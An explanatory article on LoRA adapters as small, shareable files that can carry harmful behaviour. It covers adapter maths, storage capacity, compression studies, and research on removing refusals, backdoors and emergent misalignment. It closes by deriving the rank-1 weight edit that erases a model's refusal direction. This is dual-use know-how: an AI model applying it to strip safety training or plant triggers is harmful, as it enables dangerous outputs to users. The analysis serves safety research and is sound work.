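# Low-rank adapters as small, copyable carriers of harmful fine-tuned behaviour

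## What a low-rank adapter is and why it needs its base model

A low-rank adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large language model behaves when loaded on top of that model. It is commonly called a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the training method that produces it. People make adapters to give a model a skill or a style, such as better Python or a particular tone of voice, and share them on public sites such as Hugging Face. An adapter can be a thousandth the size of the model, so it downloads quickly. An adapter can also make a model's behaviour harmful. With it loaded, a model that used to refuse dangerous requests may answer them, or may misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. Some short arithmetic determines how small the file can be and whether it works on any model other than its own.

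### Weights, fine-tuning and the frozen base model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying a list of numbers x by a large table of numbers W, called a matrix, to get the product Wx, which is passed on. The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, and they hold what the model learned in training. Pretraining sets the weights using a very large body of general text, at great expense. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, to make it good at a task or change its manner. Chat models get their conversational habits, including refusing some requests, largely from fine-tuning.

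Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so it produces a second model as large as the first. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and each fully fine-tuned version takes another 350 GB to store. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduces this storage by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to some of its weight matrices. The model with the frozen weights is the base model, and the addition, which is stored in its own file, is the adapter.

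(Older papers use "adapter" for something else: small extra layers inserted between the existing ones. Extra layers take extra time. Hu and colleagues measured slowdowns of 21% and 30% for two such designs on GPT-2 medium when it processed one short text at a time. "Adapter" here always means the low-rank kind.)

### The adapter equation

For one weight matrix, an adapter does this:

W' = W + (a/r)BA

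W is the frozen matrix of the base model. It has d_out rows and d_in columns, so it takes in a list of d_in numbers and returns a list of d_out numbers. Training produces two matrices, A and B. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, normally far smaller than d_in or d_out. The constant a (many papers write α) sets how strongly the adapter acts, and W' is the matrix the model effectively uses when the adapter is on. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. The added part is the update, ΔW.

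A multiplies the input x and reduces it to r numbers. B expands those into d_out numbers, which the model scales and adds to the Wx it would have computed anyway. The adapter can change this matrix's output only through those r numbers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by an AI company, writes BA as a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A. In each piece, the row measures how far the input points in one direction, and the column is added to the output in proportion to that measurement. A rank-1 adapter therefore makes a single measurement at each matrix and shifts the output along a single line.

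B starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect on the model's behaviour. Training then adjusts A and B and leaves W unchanged.

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", even though the weight matrices themselves do not. The equation does not guarantee this. On GPT-3, where the full rank is as high as 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two was enough for their tasks, which were ordinary ones such as turning questions into database queries. Whether such low ranks are also enough for harmful behaviours has to be tested separately.

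### Counting the numbers in the file

A holds r × d_in numbers and B holds d_out × r, so the adapter holds r(d_in + d_out) in total, while the full matrix holds d_in × d_out. The saving is large for large models because the adapter's size grows with the sum of the two dimensions, while the full matrix's size grows with their product.

Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the example width in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), and allow two bytes for each number:

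| | Numbers | Size | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 16,777,216 | 34 MB | 100% |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 8,192 | 16 KB | 0.05% |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 131,072 | 262 KB | 0.8% |

The advantage would disappear only at rank 2,048, half the width of the matrix.

A real adapter modifies many matrices. One that changes 64 matrices of this size at rank 8 holds about 4.2 million numbers, or 8.4 MB. Actual files are about that size. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports about 10 MB for an adapter to Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta whose own weights take 14 GB, or 1,400 times as much. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the storage for each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB by using a rank-4 adapter on two kinds of matrix. A hundred such versions would take about 354 GB, including the base model,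 compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

An adapter's size depends on its rank and on which weight matrices it covers. Its makers choose both, so it need not be small. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, Thinking Machines count about 3 million numbers in a rank-1 adapter covering every weight matrix and about 700 million in a rank-256 one, which takes up 1.4 GB at two bytes per number.

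### Loading, merging and combining

One of the two ways to use an adapter is to load it at run time. The base model's matrices stay in memory unchanged, and for every input the software computes both Wx and the adapter's contribution and adds them. Users can switch the adapter off or swap it for another without changing the base model. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, describes a model that holds several adapters in memory under different names, with commands to activate, disable or delete each. A server can also apply different adapters to different requests in the same batch. In vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, a user can request an adapter by name as if it were a separate model, while other requests go to the plain base model. Operators can add adapters while the server is running, though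 the documentation includes a security warning about this feature.

The other way is to merge the adapter into the base model by computing W' once for each matrix and storing it in place of W. The separate adapter file can then be deleted or kept elsewhere. The merged model runs as fast as the original, since there is no second product to compute, but it is also full size, at 14 GB rather than the adapter's 10 MB. Hu and colleagues point out that one can undo a merge by subtracting the update, but this requires the A and B that went into it. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documents one command that merges reversibly and another that drops the adapter's weights from memory, which leaves the software with nothing to subtract.

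Combining means using two or more adapters on one base model. In the simplest version the updates add up, each with a weight that the user picks:

W' = W + w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂

The sum of the two updates can have a rank as high as their two ranks added together. Liu and colleagues instead added the two A matrices, added the two B matrices, and then multiplied the results. Multiplying out (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) gives both original updates plus two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that neither adapter had in training. The cross terms did no damage in their test with two harmless adapters, one for mathematics and one for coding. Together, the adapters raised Llama-2-7B from 27.7% to 31.4% on a set of mathematics questions and from 17.4% to 22.8% on short programming problems. Both scores were slightly higher than the adapter for that subject had achieved alone. The test covered only one pair of adapters on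 one model, so it shows that combining can work but is weak evidence of how often it does.

### Why the file does nothing by itself

An adapter stores only the change, BA, to the base model's weights, W. It cannot produce text on its own because it has no vocabulary and none of the base model's layers. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* specifies that one file in a saved adapter contains the adapter's parameters and none of the base model's. Another records the settings, which normally include the rank, the names of the matrices to modify and the name of the base model. On loading, the software uses that name to fetch the base model, then attaches the adapter to it. The format recommends including the name but doesn't require it, and mathematically BA can be added to any matrix of the same shape as W.

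An adapter can have the right matrix shapes for another model and still not work there. Training fits A and B to one particular W and to the other layers of that model. A direction that A picks out of the input is meaningful only because earlier layers put some feature of the text there, and what B adds matters only because later layers react to it. Liu and colleagues describe adapters as tailored to their base for this reason. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how many bits an adapter can store per parameter in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, and likewise stress that every adapter parameter acts on the output through the frozen network.

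A harmful adapter can be small largely because it relies on its base model. To answer a dangerous question well, a model needs grammar, general knowledge and knowledge of the subject, and the base model may already have all of these. In that case, the adapter only has to store the changes that make the model use them differently.

### Full fine-tuning and steering vectors

Full fine-tuning can change a matrix by an update of any rank, while a rank-r adapter can make only a small fraction of those changes. How much this limits learning depends on the amount of training data. Thinking Machines compared the methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with ranks from 1 to 512, and found that adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, but less well when the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems,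 where the model learns from whether its answers are right, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

Adapters on the attention matrices alone, which govern how the model draws on other words in the text, did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately. This held even when the two had nearly the same number of parameters, so an adapter's file size is only a rough guide to what it can do.

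A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to a model's activations at a chosen layer while the model runs, without changing its weights. Activations are the numbers that flow through the model as it processes a text, while weights stay the same from one text to the next. A steering vector is most similar to a rank-1 adapter, which also pushes along one line, but the strength of the adapter's push depends on the input, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard on every input. If the adapter's one measurement came out about the same for every input, the adapter would act much like a steering vector.

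### Three harmful behaviours

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Removing refusals means changing the model so that it complies. Liu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning undid this safety training.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. For instance, a model that has learned to give bad advice on one subject may begin to express hostile or dangerous views on subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

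A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or a topic. On all other inputs the model responds as an unaltered one would, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. Liu and colleagues built backdoored adapters to study how such attacks would work on a site where people share adapters freely.

### How closely two base models can be related

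Whether an adapter trained for one model affects another depends partly on how the two models are related. A model's page on Hugging Face can record that it is an adapter, merge, quantised version or fine-tune of another model. Related base models are models that descend from the same pretrained weights. If two of them have the same layout and W is a weight matrix in the first, the matching matrix in the second is W + D, where D is the difference between them. Direct reuse means loading the adapter into the second model unchanged, which gives W + D + (a/r)BA. The adapter's effect there depends on how much D disrupts the computation that A and B were trained to modify.

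In a quantised copy, D is only rounding error. Quantising means storing each weight with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4, to save memory, and standard software routinely attaches adapters to such copies. In a fine-tuned descendant, D is the change made by the further training, which may be slight or extensive. A pretrained model and its chat version, such as Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat, are an important case because D then includes the changes from the training that taught the model to refuse.

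A model with an unrelated architecture has a different number of layers or differently shaped matrices, so the sum W + BA may be undefined. If two models have the same shapes but were pretrained separately, the addition runs without an error, but there is little reason for a direction in one model to mean the same thing in the other. Moving the behaviour to such a model requires conversion, which means computing or training a new adapter for it, starting from the old one.

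## How much information a fine-tuned behaviour takes up

File size is a poor measure of how much information a change in behaviour requires. A 10 MB adapter is tiny next to a 14 GB model, but it is still 80 million bits, which seems a lot for a change as simple as ceasing to refuse. The size depends only on how many numbers the adapter has and how precisely they are stored, so saving the same adapter at four bytes per number instead of two doubles the file without changing the behaviour.

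Two other quantities are more informative. An adapter's capacity is the largest amount of arbitrary information, such as a list of random numbers, that training can store in it. The information a behaviour needs is the smallest number of bits that produces the behaviour when added to the base model. An adapter's file is usually several times larger than its capacity, and a behaviour may need only a small part of that capacity. Researchers have measured both quantities using random data and harmless tasks, mostly school mathematics, so applying the results to refusals or backdoors needs further justification.

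### Measuring capacity with random text

Ordinary text is a poor test of how much an adapter can store. A model may predict a training sentence well because it has memorised the sentence or because it knows English, and the two are hard to tell apart. Tan and colleagues therefore trained adapters on random tokens, a method other researchers had devised for whole models. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) Each training sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from a list of 2,048. Picking one item out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another.

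After training, they looked up the probability p(x) that the adapted model gave to each sequence x. A compression program can use such a model to encode x in about ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x) bits, so the more likely the model finds a sequence, the shorter its code. The memorised bits are the saving on 704:

m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x))

A model needs at least 704 bits on average to encode a random 64-token sequence it has never seen. If the adapted model gives every token a probability of one half, the code is 64 bits long, so the adapter has stored 640 bits of the sequence. As a check, the researchers scored 1,024 random sequences left out of training and found less than a quarter of a memorised bit in each.

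To measure capacity, they added up the memorised bits over the training set and repeated the experiment with larger sets until the total levelled off. One rank-16 adapter stored 620,000 bits from a training set of 1.4 million bits, 620,000 from a set of 2.9 million, and 653,000 from a set of 5.8 million.

The method undercounts slightly. A pretrained model is trained on real language and assigns random tokens extremely low probability, so it initially needs more than 704 bits per sequence (1,068 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba). Training first has to remove this excess, so a sequence that the adapter has only partly learned can count as zero.

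### Two to three and a half bits per parameter

The most thorough measurements come from a toy model of 2.2 million weights, small enough to train for 256,000 steps:

| What was trained | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
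| Adapter on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Adapter on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Each adapter parameter therefore holds less information than a parameter in a fully fine-tuned model, and much less than the 16 bits it usually takes up in a file. The measured amounts were still rising slowly when training stopped, by 2 to 7% over the last doubling of training length. After 16,000 steps, they were 14 to 34% lower than their final values, but the adapters ranked in the same order.

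How much an adapter can store depends on where it is placed as well as how many parameters it has. With nearly equal parameter counts, the adapter on the feed-forward (MLP) matrices stored about one and a half times as much as the one on the attention matrices. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the gap was more than fourfold, at 2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53, although attention adapters there were sensitive to the training settings and better settings might narrow it. Tan and colleagues point out that a feed-forward update changes the model's state at the current position directly, while an attention update works through averages over earlier positions. Thinking Machines found the same ranking for learning from real text. The feed-forward advantage also appears with random tokens, which have no grammar or meaning, so it can't come only from the structure of language.

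Tan and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter covering every linear layer of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 6,400 random sequences, which together carry 4.5 million bits. The adapter stored 51% of those bits, or about 2.3 million (0.29 MB). It has 1.15 million parameters, so at two bytes each the file is about 2.3 MB, or 18.5 million bits. The stored information therefore comes to about two bits per parameter and an eighth of the file, enough for some 87,000 random eight-digit numbers.

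This reading was taken after 16,000 training steps. It had been 44% after 8,000 and was still rising, so the true capacity is higher. A similar adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B went from 2.22 to 2.53 bits per parameter when the researchers trained it four times as long. Assuming two bits per parameter, they estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model of 7 billion weights could hold about 10 MB of incompressible data, but they measured no model larger than 1.5 billion weights.

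Pretraining the toy model did not increase how much an adapter could store. After the researchers added one trainable number to rescale the model's output, an adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on an untrained copy with random weights and 2.96 on the pretrained model. Before that change, the adapter on the untrained copy stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, against 2.80 on the pretrained model, because the untrained copy could never give any token a probability above about 2%. The adapters were storing random tokens, and pretraining on English does not help with those. The base model should matter much more for a behaviour that draws on what it learned in pretraining.

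### Behavioural rate

To measure what a behaviour needs, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters and then compressed the files to various sizes, without any retraining. They loaded each compressed version back into the base model and checked how much of the benefit of fine-tuning was left. Their yardstick is the loss on held-out examples, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Write L₀ for the loss of the base model alone, L_raw for the loss with the uncompressed adapter and L_r for the loss with the adapter compressed to size r. The retained share of the gain is then:

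Retain(r) = (L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L_raw)

The value is 0 if the compressed adapter has no effect on the loss and 1 if it does as well as the original. Suppose the full adapter lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.60 and a compressed version lowers it to 0.64. The compressed version has kept 0.36 of a gain of 0.40, or 90%. The behavioural rate is the smallest size that keeps at least a chosen share τ:

R*(τ) = min{r : Retain(r) ≥ τ}

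David and colleagues normally set τ at 90%. They calculate r, in bits per value, by dividing the size of the compressed file, including the information needed to unpack it, by the number of values in the original adapter.

An adapter can lose most of its numerical precision and keep most of its effect. One set of experiments used rank-16 adapters trained on mathematics for Mistral-7B, an open model. Uncompressed, the adapters raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 61.5 percentage points. Compressing them with a simple code to about two bits per value kept 98.6% of that gain, and compressing them to about one bit per value kept 86%.

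A different code, also at about one bit per value, kept only 3% of the gain, even though it reproduced the adapter's numbers slightly more accurately, with a relative error of 0.54 against 0.56. It saved space by deleting whole rows that contributed little to the numerical error, but the behaviour depended on some of those rows. When the researchers ran the same kind of code without letting it delete rows, the retained gain went back up to 86%. The size of the change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model, because the later layers react strongly to some changes and hardly at all to others of the same size.

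A behavioural rate depends on the compression method. It gives an upper bound on the number of bits needed to reach 90%, and a better method might need far fewer.

The rate also does not simply follow the amount of information in the training data. Within one set of mathematics problems, it rose when the data contained more distinct problems. But David and colleagues also built artificial datasets whose answers depended on a known number of random bits, from 4 to 512, and the rates for these did not consistently rise with the number of bits.

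They had more success predicting the rate from the trained adapter. One can multiply the whole update by a number below 1 and find the smallest multiplier, α₉₀, that still keeps 90% of the gain. One-bit coding also shrinks the update, by a factor γ that can be computed from the adapter's numbers. The rule

R*(0.90) ≈ α₉₀/γ

had a typical error of 0.068 bits per value on 42 adapters for five base models. An adapter whose effect survives a lot of shrinking is therefore one that also survives a lot of compression. The researchers already had these rates when they wrote the rule down, so it still needs a test on new adapters.

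### The base model as information the receiver already holds

David and colleagues compared seven base models and found that the rates for the same three datasets, and the order of those rates, varied between models. A dataset for tagging items in financial reports had the lowest rate on six of the models, but on Qwen2.5-7B the mathematics dataset had a lower rate. The rate could also differ between closely related models. Keeping 90% of the mathematics gain took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

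David and colleagues explain this by treating an adapter as a message and the base model as its receiver. Someone who owns the first edition of a textbook needs only a list of corrections to have the second, not the whole book. Similarly, an adapter has to encode only what its particular base model lacks. Information theorists call what the receiver already has "side information". David and colleagues define a behaviour's description length as the length of the shortest code from which a decoder can rebuild an adapter that performs almost as well as the original on the same base model. This length can change with the measure of performance as well as with the base model. For example, a code that preserves arithmetic may lose something else that the adapter had learned.

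This view explains the results better than it predicts them. It suggests that a base model should need fewer bits for less surprising training text, yet on Mistral-7B the correlation between surprise and the number of bits needed was only 0.25. The Qwen comparison goes against the simplest version of the view, since the model specialised in mathematics needed more bits for mathematics. David and colleagues also tried a statistic computed from the data and the base model before any training, which ranked the datasets well on Mistral-7B, with a correlation of 0.92, and moderately on Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.59. In later tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a fresh selection of datasets for Qwen2.5-7B, the statistics they had fixed beforehand gave correlations between −0.4 and 0.1. For now, the only way to find out how many bits a behaviour needs on a given base model is to train the adapter and measure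 it.

### A damaged fine-tune that improved when compressed

In one experiment, compressing an adapter reversed the drop in accuracy it had caused. David and colleagues trained the adapter on mathematics problems in which each question was paired with the reasoning for a different problem, followed by the correct final answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 23.7% with this adapter. They then discarded half of the adapter's 16 directions and stored the rest at one bit per value. With the compressed adapter, the model scored 82.9%, higher than the base model and close to the 83.2% it reached with an adapter trained on the correct solutions.

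A partial explanation is that the scrambled data pushed the model in a useful direction but much too far. Let α be the strength of the update, from 0 for no adapter to 1 for the full one. For small changes, the model's accuracy behaves roughly like

accuracy(α) ≈ accuracy(0) + gα − hα²/2

where g is the initial benefit and h measures how quickly the harm builds up. If both are positive, accuracy peaks at α = g/h, and every strength up to twice that value beats the base model, even when full strength is far worse. Coarse compression weakens the update and can bring it into this range. Simple weakening recovered most of the lost accuracy, though coarse coding kept a small advantage over an equally strong update at full precision.

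When the researchers kept only some of the adapter's directions at a time, the strongest ones caused most of the damage, while several in the middle improved the score. With a plain one-bit code that kept all directions, the repair raised the damaged adapter's score from 23.7% to 65.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 15.7% to 24.2% on Mistral-7B and from 19.8% to 34.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

These results concern damaged reasoning, so they do not show that compression removes malicious behaviour. The scrambled data still contained correct final answers, so the adapter learned something useful that compression could preserve, and the harm was an unwanted side effect. In an adapter trained to comply with dangerous requests, compliance is itself the gain from training. The experiments on undamaged adapters suggest that this gain would survive fairly heavy compression, because compression does not depend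 on whether a gain is harmful or useful. David and colleagues leave open whether even ordinary training mistakes behave like the deliberate ones in their experiments.

### One bit for each number

An earlier result shows that the weight changes from full fine-tuning can also be stored at low precision. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) subtracted the weights of a pretrained model from those of its fine-tuned version and kept only the sign of each difference, plus one scaling number per matrix. It then adjusted the scaling numbers to match the fine-tuned model's outputs. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, this reduced the GSM8K score from 22.7% to 20.2% and the conversation score from 6.56 to 6.47 out of 10. Results were similar for most of the other models tested, which had up to 70 billion weights.

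Approximating the same difference with a low-rank matrix worked much worse. The GSM8K score was 5.1% at rank 16 and 11.8% at rank 128, both below the pretrained model's 13.6%. Full fine-tuning had spread its change over many directions, none of which needed much precision. A low-rank adapter might still have learned the same behaviour, because training an adapter from the start can find a different change that fits into a few directions. The scores reported for these chat models cover truthfulness, mathematics, conversation and general knowledge, but not refusals.

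A BitDelta file stores one bit for every weight, so it still takes about 0.8 GB for a model of 7 billion weights. *BQ-LoRA* (Park and Lee, 2026) applied the one-bit idea during training to adapters, which are already small. The model uses only the signs of the numbers in A and B and a learned scale for each adapted matrix. This cut a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices of Qwen2.5-7B from 19,712 KB to 1,303 KB.

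The smaller adapter also averaged higher on six benchmarks, at 66.5% against 63.7% for the 16-bit one. Much of that lead came from less forgetting. The 16-bit adapter lowered the model's instruction-following score from 54.3% to 43.3%, while the one-bit adapter lowered it only to 51.5%. On Llama-2-7B, the one-bit adapter averaged slightly lower, at 41.8% against 42.6%, mostly because it lost about nine points on questions that test truthfulness. So a fifteenfold cut in file size is possible with little or no loss in average score, but some abilities may decline more than others, and which ones do depends on the base model.

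### Learning to reason in 13 parameters

Storing each number in one bit still leaves millions of numbers: even at rank 1, the lowest possible, an adapter covering all of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices has about 3 million. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got below this limit with a method they call TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix as follows:

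W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the base model's matrix W and describe the main directions in which it already acts (the researchers used two of them). The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which all the model's matrices can share, so there can be as few as one trained parameter. Thirteen parameters at two bytes each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Those 26 bytes hold only the trained values. To use them, the software also needs the same random matrices and the base model, from which it can recompute U, Σ and V.

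Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%, and training a single parameter added about 4 percentage points.

The untrained model's score on GSM8K is somewhat uncertain. Another set of results in the same paper, with a baseline taken from earlier work, gives 88.2% for the untrained model and 91.8% for the 13-parameter version, a gain of only 3.6 points. The average over six sets of problems, most of them harder, leaves more room for improvement. It rose from 40.3% for the untrained model to 50.1% with 13 parameters and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. On this average, 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 gave 87%.

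Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mostly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Differences between models fit this idea. Larger models needed fewer parameters to get close to the performance of full fine-tuning. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models for the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If so, part of what looks like learning in 26 bytes is recovery of what the model had already learned.

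### Why supervised training needs larger updates

In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written. Training 13 parameters this way brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to only 83% on GSM8K, and training 120 brought it to 84%. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance.

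Morris and colleagues base their explanation on what each method makes the model learn. A written solution contains the reasoning that leads to the answer, along with a particular wording, order and layout. The data doesn't mark which of these matter, so supervised training teaches the model to reproduce all of them, and the incidental details use up capacity. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the only new information is whether each was right, which is at most k bits for k attempts at a problem. Features unrelated to correctness vary at random and tend to cancel out over many attempts. This is still a hypothesis, and Morris and colleagues note that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently from training on solutions from a dataset.

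Thinking Machines made a similar calculation for its own experiments. Its reinforcement learning on mathematics used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so at one bit per attempt, the adapter had to absorb at most 320,000 bits. If adapters store two bits per parameter, as Tan and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold around 6 million bits, nearly 20 times what the rewards supplied. In the supervised runs, adapters that ran out of capacity kept improving, but more slowly, and the slowdown came later for higher ranks.

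Tan and colleagues tested the argument by training the same adapter separately with supervised training and reinforcement learning. The adapter had rank 4 and 2.2 million parameters, and the base model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Both methods raised accuracy on three-digit addition from 77% to about 94%. The team then compared how well each adapter predicted the answers it had trained on with how well it predicted similar unseen answers, correcting for chance differences between the two sets. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and reinforcement learning had stored about 57. Both amounts are very small compared with a capacity of several million bits, but they exclude whatever the adapters learned about addition in general.

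In a second task, they planted secrets in the training data, in the form of questions about invented users with random codes as the answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. An eight-digit code carries 26.4 bits, of which the adapter kept 4.5 on average if the code had appeared once in the data and 23.8 if it had appeared 16 times. Reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so almost never received a reward. Reinforcement learning can thus teach an answer using little information only if the model already gives that answer at least some of the time, and it is poorly suited to teaching an arbitrary fact.

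### From mathematics to harmful behaviour

None of these six studies measured how many bits a harmful behaviour takes up. The case for expecting a small number is an analogy with mathematical skill. If a few hundred bits can get a model to use mathematical skill it already has, a few hundred bits might also get it to use dangerous knowledge it already has. How well the analogy holds depends on the behaviour.

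The comparison with the mathematics experiments is closest for removing refusals, where the update may only need to change whether the model complies. If the base model lacks the knowledge to answer, the adapter has to store that knowledge itself, at two or three bits per parameter. For emergent misalignment, the number of bits needed should depend on whether the base model already has a general tendency towards bad behaviour that narrow training can strengthen, and the mathematics experiments provide no evidence about whether it does.

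A backdoor resembles the planted secrets more than the mathematics. The link between a trigger and a response is arbitrary, so the base model cannot supply it and the adapter has to store it. But specifying a sequence of three tokens from a list of 2,048 takes only 33 bits, a negligible part of even a rank-1 adapter's capacity. The adapter must also leave the model's behaviour unchanged on every other input, and it is unknown how many bits that takes.

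The usual way of computing behavioural rate also misses backdoors, because it averages the retained gain over ordinary held-out examples, which don't contain the trigger. A compressed adapter could lose the backdoor while keeping 90% of its gain, or keep the backdoor after losing most of its gain, and the formula wouldn't show either. Measuring the rate of a harmful behaviour would require putting that behaviour into the formula, for example by replacing the loss with the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses, or with the share of triggered inputs that set off the backdoor.

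These numbers should not be expected to hold for other models. Qwen and Llama differed about tenfold in the parameters needed for the same mathematics, and two Qwen2.5 models differed more than twofold in bits per value. Each figure for the size needed is also an upper limit, because a compressed adapter that works shows that its size was sufficient, not that a smaller one would fail. Such figures can make it plausible that a very small file could carry a harmful behaviour, but they cannot establish a size below which a file is safe. Experiments on misalignment and backdoors have instead varied the adapter's rank, a cruder measure that gives little information about the number of bits.

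## Adapters that remove refusals

Researchers have used adapters to remove refusals from open models since 2023, so the evidence for this effect no longer rests on an analogy with mathematics. Later work on the models' internal activations helps explain why such a small change is enough.

### The Llama 2-Chat experiment

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in 2023 after extensive safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained adapters to undo that training, using one GPU and less than $200. With its adapter loaded, the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set. It also refused 5 of the 783 questions in RefusalBench, a set the researchers wrote themselves, compared with 744 for the original model.

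RefusalBench has another 103 questions about copyright, a subject missing from the adapter's training data. Including them raised the refusal rate only to 1.9%, which implies about a dozen refusals among the 103. The adapter's effect therefore extended beyond the topics it was trained on. It did not reduce general ability, as the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 62% to 63%, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, went from 82% to 83%.

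These refusal rates depend on the method used to identify refusals. For AdvBench, a program searched the answers for typical apologies. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies from model to model, so the AdvBench figure may be too low. The RefusalBench figure is more reliable because a person also read all 886 answers and added the refusals the program had missed. Neither count measures whether the answers were correct or useful. Lermen and colleagues withheld their training data and exact method to prevent misuse, so the experiment is better evidence of how little the attack cost than of how small an adapter it needs.

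### Measurements on later models

Newer open models have lost their refusals in the same way. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training an ordinary adapter on a handful of harmful examples gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an attack success rate of 72 to 79% on three test sets. This rate is the share of harmful requests that get past the model's refusals. It was above 70% for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and about as high for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. These rates are lower than the 99% compliance of Llama 2-Chat, but the experiments used different training data and scoring, so the gap doesn't show that newer models are more resistant.

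*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that an adapter on just one layer undid the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights. The researchers were testing a defence meant to slow harmful training. It worked against adapters only when it was set to high strength and protected more than one layer.

### A direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Every layer reads from a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. The researchers averaged this list over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference. They repeated this at different layers and positions to get many candidate directions, then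 kept the most effective one for each model. This direction, scaled to length 1, is written r̂.

They then erased this direction while the model was running, by replacing each activation x in the residual stream with

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term in brackets is a number that measures how far x points along r̂, so the formula removes that part of x and leaves the rest unchanged. With it removed, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

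Arditi and colleagues are cautious about what the direction represents. It controls refusal, but it could represent something like "harm" or "danger", or something without a simple name.

### Why erasing a direction is a rank-1 change

The same effect can be built into the weights. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, its output Wx should lose the part that points along r̂. This gives

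W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW = W + BA, with B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW

B has one column and A has one row, so the update has rank 1. It fits the adapter equation with r = 1 and the scaling factor a/r set to 1. For each input, A computes the component of W's output along r̂, and B subtracts that component from the output.

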